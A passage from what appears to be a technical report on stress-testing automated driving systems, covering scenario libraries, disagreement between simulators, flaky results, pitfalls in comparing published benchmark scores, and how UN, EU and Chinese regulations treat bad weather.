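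| SAKURA | Japanese traffic data, from a government-funded project | Mainly Japanese industry | No public ranking, but its method shaped ISO 34502 |
| SUNRISE | Other libraries, which its framework links so that users can search them together | Depends on each linked library | No public ranking |
| CommonRoad | Recorded, handmade and generated traffic, published by the Technical University of Munich | Free download | Public ranking of submitted solutions |

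Deepen AI, a company that makes software for labelling sensor data, launched the scenario database Safety Pool with the University of Warwick in March 2021 (Deepen AI, 2021). ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that the database had more than 250,000 scenarios when it opened to the public, and Innovation News Network's *World's largest scenario database for automated vehicles opens to public* reported more than 450 enrolled organisations. These figures are more than three years old. SUNRISE, a European Union research project, ended in August 2025, so its framework now depends on others to run and extend it.

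A total such as 250,000 is a poor measure of how varied a library's scenarios are. Sixteen logical scenarios, each with six parameters that can take five values, would produce that many concrete ones. The total also doesn't indicate how many scenarios involve fog, ice or floods. The libraries have no common threshold for calling a condition extreme, so even published shares of extreme scenarios would be hard to compare.

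Where scenarios come from determines what a tester can conclude from them. Many Safety Pool scenarios are designed to find failures, which makes them useful for stress tests but unsuitable for estimating how often a car would fail on the road. StreetWise and SAKURA use recorded traffic, so they can estimate how often a situation occurs, but recordings contain few examples of the worst weather. CommonRoad tests are the easiest to reproduce because anybody can download the same file, but they mainly test path planning. Like SemanticPlan, CommonRoad gives planners the positions of other road users instead of camera images, so fog makes no difference unless the tester removes the objects that fog would hide.

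### Whether the same scenario gives the same result

The same scenario files can at least run in different tools. In *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) wrote 13 scenarios in OpenSCENARIO and OpenDRIVE for the simulators OpenPASS, CARLA and CarMaker. They used the same unmodified model of a human driver in all three and observed similar behaviour, but their detailed results come only from OpenPASS. They also advise caution in comparing simulators because time steps and vehicle physics differ.

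Studies that counted passes and failures found large differences between simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated tests of a pedestrian-warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A search program generated 400 dangerous scenarios in each. The team counted a scenario as unsafe if the car came within a metre or half a second of the pedestrian and the system failed to detect them.

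Of the 229 unsafe scenarios generated in PreScan, only 78 (34%) were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, whereas 212 of the 236 generated in Pro-SiVIC (90%) were also unsafe in PreScan. With safe scenarios included, the simulators agreed on 53% of the cases generated in PreScan and 94% of those generated in Pro-SiVIC. The rate of agreement between two simulators therefore depends on which one generated the tests.

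The team had removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes as similar as possible, but the pedestrians still differed in clothing and in how they ran. In 106 of the 151 PreScan cases that became safe, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45, they still came dangerously close, but the system detected the pedestrian. The only consistent finding about the causes of failure was that the system did badly when the car travelled at 72 km/h or more.

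Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators. Under a strict rule that required a failure in all five repeats, an average of 47% of the failures from one simulator recurred in both of the others. When the search program looked for failures in two simulators at once, 70% of the results recurred in the third, so agreement between two simulators is useful but not conclusive evidence.

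In one example, a car on a 70-metre road with three curves stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in the other two. One of the simulated cars also couldn't steer as sharply as the others, so the team recommends describing the vehicle itself in the scenario definition.

### When agreement is no better than chance

Results can differ more between a simple simulator and a detailed one. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. They tested Autoware Mini, an open-source driving system, in CARLA and in a simple simulator that supplied the exact positions of obstacles. They tested FrenetiX, a path planner, in the detailed simulator BeamNG.tech and in CommonRoad's two-dimensional one. The results agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX.

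Those rates look respectable only because most runs passed. Both simulators reported a failure in 1.7% of scenarios. Among scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, both reported the failure in about 7% of cases for the first system and 4% for the second.

The paper's precision and recall figures imply that two simulators with the same failure rates but unrelated results would agree on about 78% and 67% of scenarios for the two systems. The observed agreement was therefore no better than chance for one system and slightly worse for the other. In these figures, the two agreement rates belong to the opposite systems from those in the main text, so it is unclear which system had which rate, but the comparison with chance holds either way.

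The practical consequences were clearest in a scenario where a slower vehicle cuts in. Across six searches, the team ran 3,675 tests in the simple simulator, and none produced a failure that was confirmed in CARLA, the detailed simulator. Searching directly in CARLA found 772 failures in 1,920 tests. A simple simulator can still save time if the tester knows when to trust it. The team trained a program to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the simple one only when the program predicted agreement. In the same search time, this method found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using CARLA alone.

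### Differences within one simulator

Some of the disagreement may not come from switching simulators. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeatedly ran the 220 Bench2Drive scenarios in CARLA with the same driving system. At least one safety result changed between runs in 43.6% of the scenarios (about 96). Collisions with other vehicles were among the results most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, results changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The two experiments used different driving systems and scenarios, so the simulators may not account for the whole gap.

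A scenario that fails in half of its runs will give different results in half of all pairs of runs, even on the same computer. Testers should therefore measure how often results change between repeated runs in each simulator before they attribute a difference to the simulators. One failed run on one route is weak evidence of a flaw, although an average over many routes is more stable.

None of these studies compared simulators' results in bad weather. The lane-keeping tests used simulated sunshine, the tests in *SimFusion* varied speeds, distances and traffic, and *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* left weather to future research. Results probably differ more in fog or rain, since rain weakens the lidar signal in monoDrive but not in CARLA.

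### Why a shared library is not enough

Two teams can run the same library scenario, even in the same simulator, and get different results. In *Comparison of Parametrization Approaches for Scenario-Based Testing*, Glasmacher, Sonntag and Eckstein ran 435,456 CARLA tests in which a car crosses an intersection while another vehicle comes from the right. They programmed the other vehicle to keep a constant speed, to adjust its speed until a set point in order to cause a collision, or to keep adjusting throughout.

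The third method generally caused the most crashes, but the effect depended on the system under test. For cars with automatic emergency braking, the second method caused fewer crashes than constant speed, apparently because it tended to produce a kind of conflict that the brakes could handle. No correction factor can therefore convert results from one method to another. A library search for "vehicle from the right" could return all three versions, and Glasmacher and colleagues advise against comparing results without detailed knowledge of how each team designed the scenario.

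The choice of cases matters as much. Suppose a system avoids 90% of collisions when visibility is above 100 metres and 40% when it is below. It would avoid 80% of collisions for a team with 80% of its fog scenarios above that threshold, but 50% for a team with only 20% above it. Both teams could truthfully report using the library's fog scenarios. Safety Pool's credits make different selections more likely, because what users can download depends on what they have contributed.

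The rules for passing a test also vary, sometimes within one study. In *SimFusion*, Autoware Mini failed the pedestrian test if it came within a metre of the pedestrian while moving, whereas FrenetiX failed if it came within half a metre of another vehicle.

Since 2012, P.E.A.R.S., a group of 31 companies, research organisations and universities, has worked on the related problem of harmonising studies that predict how many crashes a new system would prevent. In *Harmonized Approaches for Baseline Creation in Prospective Safety Performance Assessment*, a paper for the 2023 ESV conference on vehicle safety, Wimmer, Op den Camp and colleagues distinguish three ways to create a baseline, the set of cases that a study simulates without the new system for comparison: using recorded cases unchanged, modifying recorded cases, and generating artificial cases from traffic statistics. Two studies that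 test the same system with the same simulation models may still not be comparable if they process the baseline data differently.

For extreme conditions, each approach has a drawback. There may be too few recorded crashes in dense fog for a study that uses them unchanged. Artificial cases can be generated in unlimited numbers, but they can easily be unrealistic. For example, drivers tend to slow down in fog, so a program that draws speed and visibility independently will produce too many fast cars in dense fog. That could inflate the estimate of how many crashes a new system prevents. Readers can use the classification by Wimmer and colleagues to see which of these problems to look for.

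### Why common formats still come first

Supporters of common formats can reply that most of these disagreements would be unknown without a way to run the same scenario in more than one simulator. Moving the pedestrian-warning tests from PreScan to Pro-SiVIC took considerable engineering work during a two-month research visit, whereas Geller and colleagues could reuse one set of files in three simulators. Both projects involved more than converting scenarios, but the contrast shows why few researchers repeated tests when every simulator needed its own scripts.

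Exchange formats can also allow the same scenario to be used in simulators and real tests. A Swedish project funded by the innovation agency Vinnova described three traffic situations in OpenSCENARIO for use on driving simulators, desktop software and the AstaZero test track. The team had to adapt these test environments to the format, but that work also benefits later scenarios.

Common data formats help for the same reason. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Ozone* that public traffic datasets seldom include a matching simulator map, so research groups rebuild the same site separately, and differences between their maps can affect the results. Their platform provides shared maps and converts recordings into one format. In a check on 500 vehicles, the average position error was below 0.15 metres, and the team reports that the platform cut experiment setup time by 85%.

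A common format is necessary for a fair comparison, but it doesn't settle which scenarios are worth running. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that all the earlier reviews they examined reported a lack of standard measures of scenario quality and relevance. A common format also doesn't make a simulator credible. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked five specialists at one carmaker to rate 12 open questions about testing. The credibility of simulators scored 4.2 out of 5, and the choice of coverage measures scored 3.2. The sample is small, but the cross-simulator results support the specialists' concern about credibility.

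Until simulators agree more closely, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco's advice to check failures in a second simulator is sensible. For a test in rain or fog, the tester should first measure what each simulator does to the camera image, the lidar signal and the tyres' grip. Otherwise the same scenario file may produce a different test in the second simulator.

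## Comparing weaknesses found in different studies

Most people who want to compare two driving systems can't rerun the tests and must rely on two published numbers, often from very different set-ups. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies and found a wide range of datasets, simulators, driving systems and scores.

The reader should first write down the question the comparison is meant to answer. To find out which of two systems handles fog better, the reader needs two results that differ only in the system. If the question is whether fog or snow is worse for one system, only the weather should differ. The reader can use the eight checks below to look for any other differences.

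| Check | What to look up in both studies | If it differs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System and sensors | Software version, sensors, any exact data supplied by the simulator | The results may describe different systems |
| 2. Training data | Whether the system trained on the test's routes, objects or corruptions | Familiarity may explain the gap |
| 3. Condition and severity | Physical values, and whether the condition occurred as planned | Compare only at a shared severity |
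| 4. Level | One component or the whole vehicle | Don't convert one into the other |
| 5. Score | Formula, version and pass rule | Rescore from the logs, or stop |
| 6. Simulator and test software | Version, modifications, and the program that steers | Rerun both systems in one version |
| 7. Number of runs | Routes, repeats and separately trained copies | Work out the margin of error |
| 8. Selection | Best-of-several reporting, discarded runs, excluded cases | Ask for the results of all runs |

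### The system and its training

Two studies of the same named model could find different weaknesses if they tested different checkpoints, or saved copies of the trained network. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested three checkpoints of PlanT 2.0 on a simulated road with a car parked on each side. They narrowed the gap between the cars in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to nothing, and classed the four narrowest gaps as blocked, where the model should stop. One checkpoint stopped in 3 of its 12 runs at blocked gaps, and the other two never stopped.

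Sensors matter when comparing studies because the same corruption can affect all of one system's camera input but only part of another's. Fu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, which reads four recent images from each of three cameras, and ReCogDrive, which reads one image from the front camera. They degraded every image each model read. If another team degraded only the front camera, ReCogDrive would have no clean images, while AutoVLA would still have eight out of twelve.

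The second check is whether either system was trained on the conditions used in the test. In one of Fu and colleagues' experiments, a planner trained on both blurred and darkened images lost 1.96 fewer points under blur than one trained on darkened images alone, though developers could truthfully describe both as trained for robustness.

A model's scores on a familiar and an unfamiliar benchmark can differ for reasons other than how well it generalises. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used two CARLA benchmarks. Longest6 tests models on the same routes and towns as their training, while LAV tests them only in two towns kept out of the training data. LAV is still the easier of the two because it has less traffic, so subtracting one score from the other to measure the generalisation gap could make it look as if a model drives better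 in towns it has never seen.

### Whether the condition was the same

Two systems can look equal in a study that tests one severity and clearly different in a study that tests another. Fu and colleagues compared their final model with a closely related one. At a blur radius of 2, the final model lost 0.02 points less than the other model, on a scale of 0 to 100. At a radius of 8, the difference was 1.35 points.

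The kind of corruption matters as much as its strength. Of the 11 models that Fu and colleagues ranked, AutoVLA came sixth on clean images and last in both fog and snow, while OneVL rose from seventh to second in snow. With added image noise, only 4 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. A claim that one model is more robust than another should therefore specify the condition.

Even an exact width may not fully describe a test condition. Bulat and colleagues built a second narrow passage, between a vending machine and street barriers. SimLingo needed 2.44 metres there, the narrowest gap of any system, but 3.38 metres between the parked cars, the widest of any. HiP-AD needed 2.85 metres at the barriers, the widest of any system, but 2.51 metres between the cars, the narrowest of any sensor-based system. Two studies that used different obstacles could therefore rank these two systems in opposite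 orders, even if they reported the width to the centimetre.

The test condition also has to occur as planned. In a test of turning left across oncoming traffic, Bulat and colleagues released the oncoming cars 0.45 seconds apart. In every run, these cars crashed into each other before the tested car arrived. In another test, a vending machine tipped over as soon as the simulator placed it. The team found both faults in its recordings and excluded the results. A study that reported only its planned settings could have published failure rates for situations that never happened.

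### Parts and whole vehicles

Research on deliberate attacks often tests only individual components, not the whole driving system. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) reviewed 53 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2021, and counted 63 attacks on the AI in driving systems and defences against them. Of these, 57 (90.5%) were tested on a component such as object detection and 16 (25.4%) on a whole driving system. Ten were tested both ways, so 47 (74.6%) had only component tests. Among those for camera-based object detection, the most studied target, 7.4% were tested on a whole system.

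These percentages are out of date and don't describe how researchers test today, but the reasons results at the two levels differ still apply. A detector may miss a car that is too far away to matter, or a later part of the software may correct the mistake. Object tracking, for example, keeps a detected car in memory for a while after the detector loses it. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack can fool a camera's object detector up to 98% of the time and still not affect tracking.

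For example, suppose an attack hides a car from the detector in 98% of images, independently each time, and the tracker drops a car only after 60 consecutive misses. The chance of that many misses is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30%. In the other 70% of cases, the detector detects the car at least once and the tracker keeps it. Real misses tend to come in runs, which would help the attacker, so the true figure depends on details that a component-level percentage leaves out.

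Shen and colleagues also tested attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other. A reader who has a detection rate from one study and a crash rate from another should therefore report them separately.

### Scores that share a name

Bench2Drive's comfort score shows that a score can measure something very different from what its name suggests. It divides each run into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if acceleration, turning and similar quantities stay within limits based on human driving. A stationary car meets all the limits, but a moving car almost never did because of several programming errors. One error compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made turns look about 57 times as fast.

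*Comfortably Stuck* found a correlation of 0.97 across eight models between the comfort score and the share of time a model spent standing still. Correcting the code reduced this only to 0.66, because a waiting car still collected comfortable seconds. Dividing the route by distance instead of time reduced it to 0.06. VAD, an end-to-end model that stood still 48% of the time, fell from first place to fifth, and SparseDriveV2 rose from last to fourth. The low correlation follows from the new design, so it doesn't prove that the new score measures comfort well. But the old score would be particularly misleading in a stress test, where a car that stops moving in fog would look the most comfortable.

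Two studies can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same training if they use different versions of a benchmark. Fu and colleagues scored the same plans under both versions of NAVSIM. Extra trial-and-error training raised one ReCogDrive model's score from 86.36 to 90.71 under the first version but lowered it from 86.39 to 81.28 under the second, mainly because the second version also checks lane keeping and whether successive plans fit together smoothly.

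Driving scores can also be higher for a system that keeps driving when it should stop. At the blocked gaps, SimLingo kept driving and made contact in all 12 runs, yet its driving score averaged 52.2. The three systems that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Systems that made contact did not always score higher, since BridgeDrive also made contact every time and averaged 36.1.

Bulat and colleagues propose a score called decision accuracy, which averages how often a system passes cleanly where it can and how often it stops where it should. A car that never moved would get 0.5. BridgeDrive got 0.26, the lowest of the driving systems, although its driving score of 71.8 was the fourth highest. The same driving can therefore show a clear weakness under one score but not under the other.

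A paper may also use different scores for different benchmarks. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports the usual driving score for shorter benchmarks. For long routes it reports a normalised score, because the usual score multiplies penalties and can reward a car for stopping early. The two scores shouldn't be ranked together.

### The simulator and the software around it

Studies that use the same simulator version may still test cars under different conditions. Fail2Drive runs on a modified build of CARLA 0.9.15, for which Gerstenecker and colleagues added new animals, walls and signs and removed a "STOP" marking from one road. The standard 0.9.15 release has this marking, which could help a car that had missed the sign.

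The software that connects a model to the simulator can matter even more. Many models output a planned path, and a separate program turns it into steering. *Comfortably Stuck* found that Bench2Drive's default program often ignores the model's path and steers towards the next point on the route instead. In some scenarios, the program did this in more than half of all frames. This can hide a model's steering errors or cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

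The test software also placed these route points differently from the training data. In training, the point was typically about 5 metres ahead of the car. In the test it was typically about 65 metres ahead for UniAD, and sometimes behind the car. Correcting the two problems one after the other on ten routes gave these driving scores:

| | Default software | Model steers for itself | Route points also corrected |
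|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |

UniAD and VAD were almost tied under the default software, but after both corrections VAD's score was more than twice UniAD's. A program that ignored all the sensors and steered towards the route points at a constant 5 metres per second scored 48.6. Ten routes are too few for precise scores, but a drop of 34 points for one model and none for the other is hard to attribute to chance. Comparisons of Bench2Drive scores need to account for which steering program each study used.

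Moving to another simulator can change the result too, as several studies cited by Sorokin and colleagues have shown.

### How much identical runs differ

Repeating the same test can also give a different result. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the surrounding traffic, and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics calculations diverged. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists other causes, including small variations in how long a neural network takes to compute and delays in messages between programs.

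Estimates of how common unstable results are vary widely. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found them to be common across two simulators and five test set-ups. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found potentially unstable results in a third of CARLA scenarios, according to the summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). The same team later reported a figure of 43.6% for Bench2Drive. By contrast, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found 1 to 5%, depending on the definition of a failure. These percentages would fail several of the eight checks, so they don't show that simulators have become less stable.

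Results also vary by chance between training runs. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated the same training set-up in MetaDrive, where a fixed system usually gives the same result each time. The rate of what the paper calls catastrophes changed by 7 to 8 percentage points between the two repetitions. On the easiest level, the rate ranged from 8% to 50% across individual training runs, so a study that trained its model only once could have found any rate in that range.

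Tests on recorded data are much more repeatable, which can give a false sense of precision. *SUV* (2026) scored a fixed model on NAVSIM six times with the same seed and got 90.84 every time. These repeats rule out unstable scoring but don't show how much the score would change after retraining. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) states that its results come from one evaluation of one trained model. *Using Ensemble Diffusion* trained each model three times and tested each trained copy nine times because CARLA results vary.

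The choice of test scenes is a further source of error. NAVSIM's main test has 12,146 scenes, and their scores in *SUV* have a standard deviation of 17.84. If the scenes were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × 17.84/√12,146, or about 0.3 points. But they come from only 136 recordings, and scenes from the same recording resemble each other. Fu and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole recordings, and found a margin of about 0.75 points for a model with a similar score.

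Comparing two models on the same scenes removes much of this error, because a hard scene is usually hard for both. Fu and colleagues' final model beat a version of ReCogDrive by 0.36 points, and the paired comparison gave a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.60, which excludes zero. The two models would have looked tied if judged by their separate margins of 0.75 points each.

Measuring rare failures takes many more test cases than measuring a typical average score. *MOVER* (2026) counted 18 collisions for one model and 29 for another, each in 15,357 checks of planned positions. The first model had 38% fewer collisions, but if the models were equally safe, a difference at least this large would still occur about 14% of the time.

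### Results chosen after the fact

Some models can produce several different plans for the same scene. A few papers compare each plan with the correct answer and report only the best score. A car on the road can't choose its plan this way because it has no correct answer to consult. If half of a model's plans led to a crash, at least one of six independent plans would still be safe 98% of the time, so reporting only the best score would make the model look almost perfect.

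On NAVSIM, Fu and colleagues found that reporting the best of six plans raised three models' scores by 0.90 to 1.34 points. Changing the random seed moved the models' average scores by at most 0.18 points. The five best earlier methods were within 0.83 points of each other, so reporting the best of six plans could move a method from fifth place to first.

Much of the gain has little to do with better driving. A plan that leaves the road by a few centimetres scores zero, while a nearly identical plan that stays on it can score highly. In one scene, the best and worst of six plans from the same model were never more than 0.46 metres apart, yet two of the six scored about 87 and four scored zero. Score differences between such near-identical plans, in just over 1% of scenes, accounted for 42% of the gain for one trained copy of the team's final model.

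Averages can also leave out inconvenient cases. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports how much of the performance lost to corrupted images its method recovers, but its average includes only models that got worse under the corruption. Leaving out the others is understandable, since they have no lost performance to recover, but the average wouldn't show it if the method harmed one of them.

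The 2022 test-selection study discarded unstable tests, those that sometimes pass and sometimes fail, when it built its dataset. That makes the remaining results easier to repeat, but unstable tests are often close to a system's limit, and stress tests are meant to find such cases. It is better to keep them and report how often they failed.

### Ranking the models in Fail2Drive

Fail2Drive's main results show how the last few checks work in practice. Its 100 pairs of routes allow three rankings by success rate.

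| Model | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |

PlanT 2.0 performs best on the familiar routes, TransFuser++ performs best on the changed ones, and Orion has the smallest relative drop. For a buyer who wants a car that copes with new situations, the results on the changed routes (the middle column) matter most. The relative drop is useful for studying how a model learns, but like the resilience rate, it can make a weak model look good. Orion failed more often than TransFuser++ on the changed routes despite its smaller drop.

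Here too, the ranking depends on the score used. HiP-AD has a higher success rate than SimLingo on the changed routes, 56.7% to 55.0%. SimLingo leads 62.2 to 61.5 on Fail2Drive's combined score, which also includes the driving score.

Training also differs among the seven models in the table. Gerstenecker and colleagues used versions of TCP and UniAD that other researchers had rebuilt and trained on Bench2Drive's data. For the other five, they used the versions released by the original developers. The table therefore ranks these trained versions and can't show which design would perform best if all seven had the same training.

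Now take TransFuser++ at 61.1% and SimLingo at 55.0%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, for two success rates p₁ and p₂ on n independent routes each is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

With n = 100, this gives a standard error of 7.0 percentage points, which is larger than the gap of 6.1 points. The team ran every route with three seeds, and counting all 300 runs as independent would reduce the standard error to 4.0 points. That figure is too low for judging performance on new routes, because three runs on one route are likely to have similar results. Even with a standard error of 4.0 points, the gap is only 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2. By the first calculation, a gap of this size would need about 520 routes to reach that threshold.

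A paired test would be more sensitive. It excludes the routes where both models succeed or both fail, and checks whether one model succeeds on more of the remaining routes than chance would explain. Suppose for simplicity that each model drives each route once, and that TransFuser++ succeeds on 61 and SimLingo on 55. If TransFuser++ alone succeeds on six routes and SimLingo alone on none, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only 3% of the time. If the split is 25 to 19, the figure is about 45%. Both cases give the same averages in the published table, so researchers need the result for each route to distinguish them.

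Some differences in the table are large enough to distinguish from chance without a paired test. TransFuser++ lost 17.4 percentage points between the familiar and changed routes, which is 2.7 standard errors even if the two sets of routes are treated as independent. Orion lost 6.0 points, less than one standard error, so its true drop could be considerably larger and its place at the top of the third ranking is uncertain.

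### Which comparisons hold

Within one benchmark, a ranking of two systems is reliable if both were tested in the same software version, with the same metric and without selection, and if the gap between them clearly exceeds the margin of error. The ranking applies only to the conditions and severities tested. A drop in score between matched routes is reliable if it meets the same requirements.

Comparing scores from different papers requires more caution, even on the same benchmark. When Fu and colleagues retested two released models on Bench2Drive, one scored 76.99 instead of the published 78.37, and the other scored 72.44 instead of 74.22. Gaps of up to about two points between papers are therefore best treated as ties.

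Scores and rankings from one benchmark do not carry over to another. On Bench2Drive, HiP-AD has a reported driving score of 86.8, SimLingo 85.1 and TransFuser++ 84.2. The order is reversed on Fail2Drive's familiar routes, which also use standard CARLA scenarios, with TransFuser++ scoring 83.3, SimLingo 82.6 and HiP-AD 74.1. Relative drops are also hard to compare, because a 20% drop may come from a mild change in one benchmark and a severe one in another.

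A finding about a specific kind of failure can be applied across studies if both describe the failure in enough detail. SimLingo hit Fail2Drive's walls and kept driving at every blocked gap between parked cars, which is fair evidence that it tends to keep going when the road is closed. TransFuser++ failed at the same walls but stopped in all 12 runs at the blocked gaps. "Doesn't stop at a blocked road" is therefore too broad a description of TransFuser++, and a new test would have to determine which obstacles it stops for.

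## What regulators and safety-rating bodies test under bad conditions

Like separate studies, official tests mostly lack a single set of rules for testing every vehicle under extreme conditions. Laws on automated driving systems determine whether a maker may put a vehicle on the road, but they leave much of the testing to the maker. Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars safety stars, publishes comparable ratings, but the tests described here cover driver-assistance functions such as automatic emergency braking. These functions back up a human driver, so a good rating doesn't show that a car can drive itself in any weather.

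| Scheme | Extreme conditions named | Fixed values | Who tests | Result for each vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Weather that shortens the sensors' range | For traffic, not for weather | Maker and approval authority | Approval, no public score |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Rain, snow, fog and light level | For some traffic situations; the maker sets weather limits | Maker and approval authority | Approval, no public score |
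| UN Regulation 185 | Depends on the vehicle's ODD and safety case | Little reliance on fixed pass marks | Maker, with confirmatory tests by an assessor | Approval, no public score |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Mainly mixed traffic and system failures, according to an industry source | Technical requirements in three annexes | Maker, with checks before market access | Approval, no public score |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | Rain, fog, dirt, ice, darkness and glare | For darkness and some track set-ups, not for weather | Laboratories, but the maker for weather | Public scores and stars |

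### Exact numbers for traffic, general duties for weather

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. Germany approved Drive Pilot, the Mercedes-Benz system that hands back control in "heavy rain", under this regulation.

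The regulation is precise about another car cutting in. If the automated car is closing on it at v metres per second, the system must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The formula's first term assumes braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The formula has no term for friction. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, cars can't brake harder than about 3.9 m/s², so a car would need a gap of about 16 metres.

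The regulation has no such formula for weather. When conditions shorten its sensors' range, the system needs a strategy such as slowing down or returning control to the driver. The maker describes this strategy, and the authority assesses it. A maker can therefore get approval for a system that stops working in heavy rain, even though the regulation doesn't define heavy rain.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 applies to fully automated vehicles, such as robotaxis and driverless shuttles. Rain, snow, fog and light level are among the conditions that an ADS must recognise to determine whether it is inside its ODD, but the manufacturer sets the measurable limits. According to the regulation's preamble, performance requirements and tests are not enough for systems this complex. The manufacturer must also supply documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

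*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment from March 2026, adds rules and tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It also lifts a limit for valet parking. Since 2022, makers could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU.

One of the new tests puts an obstacle at up to eight places along the car's path, for example behind a curve or within the first metre of a downward ramp. The car must stop before the obstacle and continue once someone removes it. The test specifies exact positions for the obstacle but no light level or wetness for the ramp. The manufacturer chooses the size of the obstacle, which represents the smallest pedestrian or other vulnerable road user the system can detect. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and may add further conditions, so two authorities could test the same car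 differently.

### The new UN regulation and China's standard

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated vehicles, in two matching versions because countries belong to two different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The US, Canada and China voted for the version under a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition. NHTSA had invited public comments on the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

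The version with mutual recognition, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which seems unlikely because the June vote was unanimous.

The regulation requires an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026), and manufacturers must demonstrate this in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. This standard is hard to apply in fog, because an assessor would need to know how fast a competent driver would go when visibility is 50 metres, and whether that driver would set off at all.

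The regulation relies more on the maker's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict tests with pass marks, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group told the UN forum, as quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The assessor still runs some confirmatory tests. The choice of tests should depend on the vehicle's ODD and the scenarios in its safety case, according to a European Commission proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The assessor may use simulation, provided the test is within the simulator's capabilities. By that standard, a simulator like CARLA, in which rain doesn't affect grip, would be unsuitable for confirming a claim about braking in the rain.

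China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Level 3 systems can ask a human to take over, while Level 4 systems need no human within their operational design domain. The standard's benchmark is a qualified and attentive human driver, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). If the driver of a Level 3 car doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to the safest possible state. This matters in bad weather because a car can enter a fog bank before a distracted driver can take control.

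潘 (2026) reports in *自动驾驶“强标”获批！跑一亿公里也不算数？*, an article for the Chinese newspaper IT Times, that the maker has to prepare a safety case with three levels: a claim that the system poses no unreasonable risk, arguments for each kind of risk, and reproducible evidence from simulation, tracks and roads. One industry source told the newspaper that the standard gives priority to pedestrians and cyclists weaving through traffic, and to what happens after a system fails. Neither article mentions a rain rate or a visibility limit. China's delegate told the UN forum that the national rules follow the UN draft but add more detailed provisions.

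### Whether to prescribe tests or audit a safety case

When a regulator prescribes a test, it sets the conditions, the procedure and the pass mark. In an audit, the maker explains why its vehicle is safe, and an assessor examines the reasoning and evidence and may repeat some of the tests.

The main argument for prescribed tests is that every vehicle faces the same conditions. A manufacturer can't choose mild fog for its own test, outsiders can repeat the test, and results for different vehicles can be compared directly. This makes prescribed tests better for comparing weaknesses.

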